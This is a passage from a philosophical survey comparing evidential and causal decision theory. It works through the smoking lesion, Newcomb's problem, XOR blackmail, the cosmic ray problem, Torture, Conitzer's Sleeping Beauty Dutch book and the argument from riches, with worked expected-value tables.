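The complaint matters to them partly because they compare decision theories only for agents with an accurate picture of their situation. A philosopher who wants good advice for any reasonable set of beliefs could let the agent be wrong about her neighbours. But in Schwarz's version she doesn't have to be wrong. Carriers want to smoke so badly that they will smoke even if they follow EDT, and non-carriers who follow it will refrain, so the correlation holds even when everyone in the population follows EDT.

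In Schwarz's version, it is hard to believe that the woman doesn't know she lacks the craving. Schwarz notes that many popular psychological theories explain behaviour by desires people don't know they have. That is plausible for an unacknowledged wish to please one's father, but one would expect her to notice that she doesn't have a craving worth dying for. Schwarz thinks the case looks coherent, though he isn't fully convinced. It probably is coherent, but it isn't the everyday medical example that critics of EDT began with.

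### A lesion that changes the decision rule

Two people with the same beliefs and desires can still choose differently if one follows CDT and the other EDT. A lesion could therefore influence whether people smoke by influencing which rule they follow. In that case, the woman could know everything about her desires and still learn nothing about whether she has the lesion. Nozick discussed a scenario of this kind in 1969, and Neal reads him as finding it about as plausible as the other medical examples.

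Eells thought a rational agent could ignore the possibility that a common cause influences which decision rule she uses. She knows some decision theory and believes she is rational, and being rational determines which rule she uses. A common cause might change a rational person's probabilities and desires, but not her decision rule. She will also expect whatever made her rational, such as her training and her genes, to far outweigh any influence the common cause might have on her rule.

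Ahmed's argument in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is about people who have never heard of the lesion. If the case is at all realistic, even among them, those with the lesion will smoke more than those without it. But since they see no connection between smoking and a lesion, CDT and EDT give them the same advice. Switching them from one rule to the other would not change how much they smoke, so the lesion must affect their smoking in some way other than by changing which rule they follow.

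Neal, writing in August 2026, accepts this reasoning for a population in which some people are ignorant of the facts. He then describes a population in which everyone knows the following history. Long ago, everyone mistakenly believed that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it. Everyone also wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others abstained. Later, researchers established that smokers did by then get more cancer. They also randomly assigned people to smoke or not, enforced the assignment, and found no difference in cancer rates. They interviewed smokers and non-smokers and found no difference in their beliefs or desires about smoking. Neal argues that the only remaining explanation is a common cause that promotes both cancer and the use of a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

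Neal's answer to Eells is that people can try hard to be rational and still get decision theory wrong. Whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, many careful people on the other side have been mistaken for decades. Neal also points out that Ahmed departs from his own position when discussing the prisoner's dilemma, where he argues that a common cause that affects how people deliberate can defeat the tickle defence.

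Neal grants that his story is implausible, though not much more so than the usual one. It matters because the woman feels nothing beforehand that could screen off her choice, so EDT seems to tell her to abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. He compares her to someone who notices that good reasoners get cancer more often than bad ones, perhaps because a single gene affects both. It would be bizarre to start reasoning badly to protect one's health.

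Another of Ahmed's arguments, which Schwarz reconstructs, has some force when the lesion acts on desires, but it doesn't help EDT in Neal's story, where the lesion acts on the decision rule. Suppose smoking is worse news than refraining, and the woman knows that if she refrains it will be for that reason. Then refraining tells her only that she is inclined to follow EDT. According to the argument, this tells her nothing about the lesion, so smoking wasn't worse news after all, which contradicts the supposition. But in Neal's story, learning that she is inclined to follow EDT is good news about the lesion, so the contradiction never arises.

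A defender of EDT could extend the defence to decision rules. If the woman already knows that she follows EDT, she has the good news before she chooses and smoking won't change it, so EDT permits her to smoke. This helps committed followers of EDT who know themselves well. But most people have never considered which rule they use and would find out only by choosing. EDT is meant to advise them too, so Neal's case is still a problem for it.

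### Whether the defence leads to two boxes

Eells applied his argument to Newcomb's problem and concluded that EDT recommends taking both boxes. If the factors the predictor relied on can influence the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those beliefs and desires are, then her choice gives her no evidence about the contents of the opaque box.

Ratifiability leads to the same answer. If she has decided on one box, her probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. If she has decided on both, taking one is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Eells's and Jeffrey's proposals as ways of constructing the agent's beliefs so that her probability of one-boxing goes to zero, leaving two-boxing as the only act EDT can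 evaluate.

Eells and Jeffrey wanted EDT to agree with CDT, so this was no embarrassment to them. But they said little about how an agent comes to know her beliefs and desires well enough, and Skyrms's models of deliberation seemed to show that she might not. In these models she starts with some probability P that she will take both boxes, and keeps adjusting it towards whichever act currently looks better:

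$$\frac{dP}{dt} \propto EU(\text{two boxes}) - EU(\text{one box})$$

Each adjustment is also evidence about the prediction, so the expected utilities change as she deliberates. Deliberation stops when she is certain what she will do, or when the two acts look equally good and she has no reason to adjust further. If it stops because the acts look equally good, she hasn't settled on two-boxing.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that a better account of rational deliberation does break the correlation, so that a follower of EDT ends up taking both boxes. He doesn't claim that it always makes the two theories agree, and Khan shows that it may not in Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, the outcome of the agent's deliberation doesn't depend on exactly how her growing self-knowledge weakens the correlation. In Death in Damascus it can, and EDT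 and CDT then agree only under assumptions that Khan finds questionable.

Neal objects to the result even for Newcomb's problem, because Eells's proof requires everyone who faces the boxes to be perfectly rational. Perfectly rational people would all make the same choice, so predicting it would take no skill. The problem is interesting only if some people take one box and others take two, and if the predictor detects, among other things, how each of them reasons.

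Ahmed uses the tickle defence for the smoking lesion but recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. Like Neal, he assumes that nothing the agent knows about herself makes her relevantly different from everyone else who faces the boxes. This is plausible as far as her desires and beliefs go. Everyone in the story wants the money and believes the same things about the set-up, so introspecting on these desires and beliefs won't reveal what the predictor foresaw.

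Ahmed says that an agent who does have evidence of this kind isn't facing a genuine Newcomb problem. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers earlier in the session. Supposedly, 92% of those who took only one box had found the large prize in it, against 17% of those who took both. The program didn't exist, but 65% of the subjects took one box. Ahmed suggests that they believed the program had detected their initial inclinations. If so, they could notice those inclinations themselves, and under EDT they should have taken both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow from such a belief, but sees little reason to think the subjects held it.

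Ahmed's view that an agent should smoke in the Smoking Lesion and take one box in Newcomb's problem is consistent, but it depends on what she can learn about herself in each case. In the Smoking Lesion, her craving must give her as much evidence about the lesion as smoking would. In Newcomb's problem, nothing she notices while deliberating must give her evidence of what the predictor relied on.

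## Cases that the tickle defence does not answer

The smoker can learn about the lesion from her craving because the lesion leads to smoking by causing the craving. Critics of EDT have looked for cases in which knowing her own desires would not help an agent in this way. In each, an act is good news about something it can't affect, and the agent gets that news only from the act. The best known are XOR blackmail, the cosmic ray problem and Torture.

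### XOR blackmail

A woman hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies and never makes a mistake finds out whether the rumour is true. He also works out what she would do if she received a certain letter from him. In the letter he asks her for $1,000 and explains that he has sent it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

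1. The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
2. The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true.) The letter arrives, and she has to decide whether to pay.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use this case in place of the smoking lesion for two reasons. The woman doesn't have to be unsure of her own desires, and they think the tickle defence can't touch it. A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, MIRI's *New paper*, goes through the four possibilities:

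| House | What she does if a letter comes | Does a letter come? | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites | Pays | No | $1,000,000 |
| Termites | Refuses | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Pays | Yes | $1,000 |
| No termites | Refuses | No | $0 |

Once she has the letter, only the second and third rows are left. If she pays, her house is free of termites, and if she refuses, it is infested. So

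$$V(\text{pay} \mid \text{letter}) = -1{,}000 \qquad V(\text{refuse} \mid \text{letter}) = -1{,}000{,}000$$

and under EDT she pays. But the termites were there or not before the predictor wrote to her, and sending him money doesn't remove them. Refusing causally dominates paying, because it leaves her $1,000 better off whether or not the house is infested.

The cost of being someone who pays is easier to see from all four rows. Let p be the chance that the house has termites. Someone who pays when she gets the letter has an expected loss of

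$$1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p)$$

and someone who refuses has an expected loss of 1,000,000p. Payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do. They also lose an extra $1,000 whenever their houses are sound, which comes to (1 − p) × $1,000 on average.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) first presented the case, with larger sums, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They called it Evidential Blackmail and made the victim an artificial agent that trades shares. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will force out the chief executive of a company it has invested in and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher who has read the agent's source code sends it a message on the same terms as the termite letter and asks for $100 million. An agent that would refuse has an expected loss of $600,000 (0.4% of $150 million), while one that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2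 million. An EDT agent pays anyway, because once the message has arrived it compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and the 0.4% no longer enters the calculation.

Yudkowsky dislikes the name "blackmail" because the predictor threatens nobody. In his short wiki entry *termite dilemma*, the predictor checks which buildings are sound and then writes to every follower of EDT in town who owns one and can spare $1,000. The predictor has no reason to write to people who would refuse to pay, except perhaps to keep up his reputation for honesty. Even then, he would write only to those who have termites, and they would get an accurate warning for free.

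### The reply that payers do better

A defender of EDT can answer that the woman already holds the letter, so she isn't choosing among the four rows. Of the people who hold such a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, and she would rather be in the first group.

That is true, but the groups consist of different people. Take 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, with termites in 10% of each group's houses:

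| | Letters to sound houses | Letters to infested houses | Infested houses in all | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 900 | 0 | 100 | $100,900 |
| Refusers | 0 | 100 | 100 | $100,000 |

The predictor never writes to the 100 payers with termites, and the only refusers he writes to are the 100 who have them, so among people who receive letters, all the refusers have termites and none of the payers do. This selection makes a useless payment look as if it prevents termites, just as the hospital in the earlier example made a useful drug look deadly by giving it mainly to severe cases.

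The reply is still consistent with EDT, under which the woman should take account of everything she knows, including that she has received the letter. Someone who already accepts EDT may not be persuaded by an average that includes people who never got one, and Soares and Levinstein expect some readers to feel tempted to pay. But defenders of EDT often argue for one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer, and that argument is harder to use here. Among everyone the predictor considers, payers end up poorer, and they end up richer only if we leave out the people he chose not to write to.

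### What she would have to know about herself

In the lesion case, a common cause links smoking to cancer, but no common cause links paying to termites. Before the letter arrives, a disposition to pay is no evidence about the state of the house. It becomes evidence once the letter arrives, because the letter is a common effect of the state of the house and what she will do. Similarly, flat batteries and empty fuel tanks are unrelated, but when a car won't start, finding fuel in the tank is evidence that the battery is flat.

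According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the woman therefore pays even if she knows exactly what she believes and wants. If this knowledge doesn't settle what she will do, she can still suppose either act, and refusing still implies termites because the predictor makes no mistakes. If it settles that she will pay, she knows the house is sound, but she can't use EDT to see that refusing would save her $1,000 because she gives refusing a probability of zero. They conclude that the only way to stop her paying is to make her certain in advance that she won't. Following a remark by the philosopher James Joyce, they add that a theory of rational choice is of little use if someone else must first find the right act and convince the agent that she will perform it.

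Their argument needs a predictor who forecasts her act better than she can by looking inward. He can be fallible, at least if she has no special insight into herself. With a 10% chance of termites and a predictor who is wrong 1% of the time, her probability for termites after the letter is about 0.1% if she pays and 92% if she refuses. Under EDT she pays whenever his accuracy is above about 50.14%. But suppose the predictor errs only because people sometimes act against an inclination that both he and they can detect. If she notices that she is inclined to pay, she can already infer from the letter that the house is sound, and refusing wouldn't change that, so under EDT she can keep the $1,000. The tickle defence therefore works against this kind of predictor, and the case has to exclude him, much as Neal's conditions do for Newcomb's problem.

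Ratifiability raises the same issue. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't help, because the woman pays even when she knows she is going to. They are right if the predictor foresees the act itself, including any last-minute change of mind. Suppose she has decided to pay. Paying costs $1,000, while backing out would mean the house had termites all along, so paying is ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse, paying after all would be much better news, so refusing is not ratifiable. Jeffrey's test then requires her to pay.

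The answer changes if the predictor foresees only her decision, as the earlier calculation for Newcomb's problem assumed. Once she has decided to pay, the house is sound even if she backs out, and backing out saves her $1,000. If she has decided to refuse, the house is infested and paying would only add to her losses. So refusing is the only ratifiable act. The letter is about what she will do, which favours the first reading, but someone who accepts Jeffrey's test has more grounds to object than Yudkowsky and Soares allow.

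### Acts she is almost certain she won't perform

The conditional probability Pr(K | A) is the probability of K and A together, divided by the probability of A, so it is undefined when A has probability zero. If a woman can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1, EDT gives her no way to evaluate taking the $100. In Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of the theory, she ignores acts of probability zero, so she takes the $1. They credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing in 1977 that extreme enough prior beliefs can make a follower of EDT do anything.

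The difficulty is more serious for a computer program than for a person. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if a deterministic program had an accurate enough description of itself and its surroundings, it would give probability zero to every act except the one it was going to perform. They think that making the program artificially uncertain about itself is an unsatisfactory solution.

For people, the usual answer is that nobody should be completely certain what she will do, since a stray cosmic ray might strike her brain and change what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares based the cosmic ray problem on that answer. In it, a woman must choose between taking $1 and taking $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she will have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

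Suppose she is nearly sure that she takes the $1 unless a ray interferes. Then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has struck, and it would be worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900 to her, so she takes the $1. Her expectation is correct, because she takes the $100 only when a ray makes her do it.

How sure does she have to be? Say the chance of a ray is one in a million, and let q be her credence that she would take the $100 if no ray struck. These are the values of taking the $100, which she compares with about $1 for taking the $1:

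| q | Probability of a ray, given that she takes the $100 | Value of taking the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | $99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | −$400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.9% | −$899 |

Taking the $1 has the higher expected value only if q is below about nine in a million, so even a woman who was 99.9% sure that she would take the $1 would take the $100.

If she starts out nearly sure that she will take the $100, then taking the $1 would be the sign of a ray, so she takes the $100 and her expectation is again correct. Two people with the same desires and the same information about cosmic rays could therefore both follow EDT perfectly, and one would get $1 while the other got $100. A follower of CDT takes the $100 in both cases, because her choice has no influence on whether a ray has struck. If someone warned her that she took the $100 only when rays hit her, she would still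 take it and prove the warning false.

A defender might reasonably ask how a sensible person became so sure that she would take $1, even though she prefers $100 and normally gets what she wants when it is in front of her. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how she formed the belief, but their example shows that EDT won't correct it once she has it. She also can't fault the belief for being inaccurate, because she makes it true by acting on it.

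Another reply, a version of Ahmed's reply to van Fraassen, is that an agent chooses only what to try to do. If a ray interferes between her decision and the movement of her hand, then trying to take the $100 is not evidence of a ray, so according to EDT she should try. That seems to me a good reply to this version of the case.

The tickle defence fails if the ray changes the decision itself, because deciding on the $100 is then as good a sign of a ray as taking it. Ratifiability doesn't rule out the $1 either. Once the agent has decided on the $1, ending up with the $100 would be a sign of a ray, so sticking to the $1 looks best. Sticking to the $100 looks best for the same reason if she has decided on that.

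### Torture

Isaacs and Levinstein give a case that needs no exotic predictor. Kidnappers hold a man, John, and toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually release him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. John first spends two rounds in a cell and sees a light in each round. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with 90% probability and red with 10%, and if it landed tails, these probabilities are reversed.

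John has nothing to decide if the light is green, but if it is red he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it is sure to show red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he decides the same way whenever he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

If John doesn't pay, the red light is ordinary evidence, and his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he pays, the two lights are either red and red or green and red. After red and red, the chance of torture is 90%, because the rigged second light carries no information. After green and red, it is 50%, because the two lights are equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions. Since John might be in either round, his credence in torture is between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying is therefore better news than not paying, and under EDT he pays, provided he cares enough about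 avoiding torture. But the coin has already landed, so paying has no effect on whether he is tortured.

Some philosophers regard memory loss as a failure of rationality in itself. For these philosophers, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest giving John a twin, with both twins sure they will make the same choices.

#### How John should update

John's uncertainty about which round it is is self-locating, meaning that he could know everything about how the coin and the lights behaved and still not know where he was in that history. Philosophers disagree about how self-locating evidence should affect beliefs about the rest of the world, and the first version of Torture depends on the answer.

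According to what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, only evidence about what the world as a whole is like should change John's credence about the coin. On this view, when John sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at least once. The chance of at least one red light is 99% if the coin landed tails and 19% if it landed heads. Paying changes neither figure, because John can rig the device only after he has seen red. His credence in torture is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.19), or about 0.84, whether he pays or not, so under EDT he keeps his dollar.

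Most specialists reject the thesis, and an example from Isaacs and Levinstein shows why. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John is then certain to see both colours however the coin landed. The thesis therefore implies that no flash he sees is evidence about the coin, even though green flashes are more common after heads.

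Their second version doesn't depend on the dispute. The captors toss another fair coin to decide whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John can now never have the same experience twice, and the main theories of self-locating belief all agree about what he should think. Suppose he sees a dim red light. We can check the result by imagining 4,000 prisoners, with the coins falling in exactly their expected proportions, so that 2,000 face torture. Each prisoner sees one dim light. These are the numbers for whom it is red:

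| | Face torture | Will go free | Share facing torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody pays | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| If everyone pays on seeing red | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

Paying leaves the number of victims at 2,000. It gives 180 more prisoners a dim red light, and half of them will go free, so a dim red light becomes slightly weaker evidence of torture. John's credence in torture falls from 0.9 to about 0.867. He pays at most $2 over the two rounds, so under EDT he should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. Isaacs and Levinstein report that he also prefers this to paying only for dim red lights or only for bright ones.

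They compare John to a woman who gets migraines. A biotech company warns her the day before each attack, and for an extra fee it will also send her false warnings at random, so that any one warning is less worrying. Nobody should buy that service, and EDT doesn't recommend buying it, since her risk of a migraine stays the same. But if she received a warning, it would be good news to learn that she had bought the service in the past. Similarly, paying the dollar now gives John evidence that he paid in an earlier round, and hence that the red light in front of him may mean nothing.

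#### Possible defences

EDT sometimes has a better reason for recommending that an agent pay to avoid information. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She knows that if she sees the contents she will take both boxes, and that the predictor will have foreseen this. EDT recommends paying, so that she will later take only one box. Isaacs and Levinstein regard this as less damaging than Torture because she is at least protecting a later choice, whereas John has no later choice that the lights could improve.

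Isaacs and Levinstein cite a possible objection of Ahmed's to the word "ostrich", which Lewis used for someone who manages the news. For Ahmed, an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that made everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, since learning that one had taken it would not be good news about anything else. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, and say they don't want to argue over a definition. Whatever we call it, John is paying for a change in his evidence that makes no difference to what happens to him.

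The tickle defence has little force here. The important fact is whether John actually paid in the other round, and he is certain that his choices match. Even if he notices an inclination to pay, his choice is still evidence about the other round as long as he could still choose either way. Isaacs and Levinstein say that the case still works if he is slightly less than certain. A defender could then argue, as with an imperfect predictor, that if John's choices match only because the same inclination causes both, and he can detect that inclination, he already has his evidence about the other round before he chooses.

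Ratifiability does better. Suppose the evidence about the other round comes from John's decision and not from handing over the money. If he has decided to pay, his credence in torture is 0.867 whether or not he hands over the dollar, so he does better to keep it. The same is true if he has decided not to pay, so not paying is the only ratifiable act. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they reply that such requirements sometimes forbid every available act and that their target is classic EDT. The case of the traveller in the cellar gives a further reason to distrust the requirement. Still, Torture doesn't refute someone who accepts ratifiability and its other consequences.

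### Conitzer's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they guarantee her a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs one against followers of EDT. It relies on memory loss, much as Torture does.

In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. "Halfers" think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3.

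Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails, and at each awakening she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If she buys every bet, she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands. But a halfer who follows EDT refuses the awakening bets. She reasons that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice on both days, so buying would lose her 20 on tails and gain her only 10 on heads. Rachael Briggs later proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are both safe from Dutch books in problems of this type, so EDT seemed to do rather well in the comparison.

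Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. In his variant she always wakes on both days, and two fair coins settle the colours of her rooms. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it landed "opposite". If she accepts everything, her gains and losses are:

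| Rooms on Monday and Tuesday | Sunday's bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, white | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Followers of both theories accept Sunday's bet, which has an expected gain of 1. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four rows remain, and halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. Under CDT she considers only the bet in front of her, which returns 22 on average and costs 24, so she refuses it. Under EDT she also notices that white and black play exactly the same role in the set-up. If she accepts in a white room, she very probably accepts in a black one too, so "opposite" would bring her 18 and not 9:

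$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 18 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 24 = 4$$

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in a black room. She is then certain to lose 2.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased sample. In three rows, Beauty wakes in a black room at some point. Being in a white room rules out the last row, the only one where accepting the bet in a black room costs her money, so she counts the benefits of accepting in black rooms and leaves out the cost.

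The argument depends on a follower of EDT treating her current choice as evidence about what she does when she has different but symmetrical information. This is hard for her to deny, since she has no reason to favour one colour over the other. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives conditions under which a thirder who follows CDT avoids Dutch books. She must know the bets in advance, her betting must not affect later awakenings or other bets, and situations she can't tell apart must come with the same bet. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers against Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory to use in the Sleeping Beauty problem. That defence does not answer Conitzer's bets, which work against a follower of EDT whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

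### Where the cases differ

XOR blackmail, the cosmic ray problem and Torture all use the weighting by Pr(K | A) that separates EDT from CDT, and none of them requires the agent to be mistaken about what causes what. But they rest on very different assumptions. XOR blackmail needs a predictor who knows the woman better than she knows herself. Torture needs erased memories or a perfectly matched twin, but only ordinary self-prediction. The cosmic ray problem needs no such predictor, memory erasure or twin, but it starts from a belief that few reasonable people would have. Torture is probably the hardest of the three for a defender of classic EDT to dismiss, and XOR blackmail is more awkward for a defender who accepts ratifiability, because on one natural reading ratifiability requires the woman to pay.

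In XOR blackmail the harmful act becomes good news only when the letter arrives, and in Torture only when the light turns red. Before the letter, a follower of EDT expects to be (1 − p) × $1,000 better off as a refuser. Before the first light, John's credence in torture is 0.5 whether or not he is going to pay. A defender could therefore keep EDT's conditional probabilities but have agents stick to the plan they would have chosen earlier, an idea that updateless decision theory develops. This wouldn't help the woman in the cosmic ray problem, because she makes no observation before she chooses and her trouble comes from her initial belief about herself.

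## What it means for a decision theory to win

In XOR blackmail, people who pay end up poorer than people who refuse, and critics hold this against EDT. Defenders of EDT make a similar argument from Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers go home with far more money than two-boxers. They ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Everyone in these cases wants the money, but the results alone don't settle which theory is better. Judging who does better means comparing some people with others, and EDT and CDT favour different comparisons.

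### The argument from riches

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend the argument, which in their version runs roughly as follows.

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers have a higher average return than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

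With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that the argument from this difference is the only one for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, so Ahmed's case for one-boxing depends heavily on it.

Two-boxers accept the first two steps but deny that the averages count against their choice. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for them that they never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was no million to be had, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe turns the complaint back on a one-boxer, telling her that she would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, whatever the prediction was.

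Wells developed this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). He points out that the argument begs the question if it assumes that the rational act is the one with the highest average return among those who choose it, since that is just EDT. He thinks the argument's defenders should present it as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers get rich, and the best explanation is that they are following good advice.

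Wells argues against that explanation by changing the problem so that an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. A blue-eyed man who takes one box every month nearly always gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed man who takes both nearly always gets $1,000. The blue-eyed man is richer because of his eye colour, and he forgoes $1,000 a month by leaving the second box. EDT would advise both men to take both boxes, because they know their own eye colour and it screens off any link between their choice and the money. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He thinks one-boxers get rich because they have this property, not because they choose well.

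The example shows that a gap in wealth can have nothing to do with good choices, but it is less clear that Newcomb's problem is like this. If the blue-eyed man had changed his mind about the boxes, no one would have had reason to doubt that his eyes were blue. The brain property is closely tied to the choice, and a one-boxer will say that this makes the blue-eyed man a poor comparison.

Lewis's reply also depends on what we count as an opportunity. In Frankfurt cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man decides to do something for his own reasons, but a neuroscientist would have made him do it if he had shown any sign of deciding otherwise. Advocates of these examples say that he is responsible for what he did even though he had no opportunity to do anything else. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who describes the man this way can't use Lewis's reply.

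Whether the man could have decided otherwise and whether a two-boxer could have got the million both depend on what we hold fixed. The neuroscientist does not in fact intervene, and if we hold that fixed, nothing prevents the man from deciding otherwise. To say that he lacked the opportunity, we have to suppose that he would have shown a different sign beforehand if he had been going to decide differently. But if we suppose the same about a two-boxer, the predictor would have seen a different sign in her too, so she did have an opportunity to get the million. This argument does not apply to two-boxers who think the man could have done otherwise.

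### Why Lewis called it a standoff

Lewis concluded that one-boxers don't have to agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, though he had hoped to show that they should. Suppose a predictor announces that he will now leave the million only for people he expects to make whichever choice EDT condemns.

If EDT rules out one-boxing, then taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends one-boxing. By the same reasoning, if EDT rules out two-boxing, it recommends two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two acts equally, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and EDT doesn't rank them equally. The announcement therefore contradicts itself, as long as the agent believes it and trusts the predictor's skill.

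Some people suggested to Lewis that a follower of EDT might be certain that she will do whatever EDT recommends, infer that there is no million for her, and take both boxes. He replied that if she is already certain what she will do, she is no longer deliberating.

Followers of EDT can therefore consistently hold that rational people end up rich unless something surprises them, and followers of CDT that rational people may not end up rich even when they know exactly what to expect. Lewis regretfully called this a standoff. A later paper, *Richness and rationality*, also defends the view that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

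### Whom to compare with whom

Isaacs and Levinstein state the causal reply as an objection to the comparison. In a room containing only $1,000, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. In a room containing $1,001,000, two-boxers get all of it and one-boxers get $1,000,000. Two-boxers do better in each room, but one-boxers are usually in the room with more money.

A follower of CDT wants to compare people for whom the same facts are already settled, whether or not they know those facts, while a follower of EDT wants to compare people who have the same evidence when they choose. Neither simply looks at who ends up with the most money overall.

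If the opaque box is open to inspection, a follower of EDT would pay not to look inside, as in the variant with the $1 fee. Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 if the predictor is right 90% of the time, because looking and then taking both boxes is worth $101,000 on average, while taking one box without looking is worth $900,000.

People who look for free and then take only the opaque box, even if they can see that it is empty, average $900,000 and pay no fee, so they are the richest group. Wells calls them insane. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, uses a similar case to dismiss the argument from riches altogether.

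A follower of EDT has to agree that people who see that both boxes are full and take only one choose badly. She can say that they get $1,000,000 when they could have taken both and got $1,001,000. That is a fair argument, but she is comparing only people who have seen the same thing, and someone who takes both boxes in the standard Newcomb problem may ask why she doesn't go further and compare only people whose boxes have the same contents. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need this argument, because FDT recommends taking one box even when the agent can see that both are full.

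### Arntzenius's baseball bets

Lewis's proof is about a single choice that an agent makes with the evidence she has at the time. It leaves open whether a follower of EDT can foreseeably lose money over a series of choices. Arntzenius describes a woman, Mary, who bets on many games between two baseball teams. She is sure that the Yankees will win 90% of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets:

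| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses $0.70. With no further information, EDT and CDT both recommend the Yankees.

But just before Mary chooses, a perfect predictor of her bets and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If he says she will win, a bet on the Red Sox will bring her $2 and a bet on the Yankees only $1. If he says she will lose, a bet on the Red Sox will cost her $1 and a bet on the Yankees $2. Under EDT she bets on the Red Sox after either announcement. If the Yankees do win 90% of the games, she loses $70 over a hundred games, while someone who bet on the Yankees every time would gain $70.

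A breakdown of the hundred games shows how both calculations can be right:

| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10 games, +$2 each | 90 games, −$1 each | −$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90 games, +$1 each | 10 games, −$2 each | +$0.70 |

The Red Sox bettor does better in each of the two middle columns but much worse overall. The hospital figures had the same pattern, but there it was right to compare patients with equally severe cases, because the drug did not affect severity. Here, the announcement is partly a forecast of Mary's own bet. Red Sox bettors hear "you will lose" nine times as often as Yankees bettors, and a comparison within each column leaves this out.

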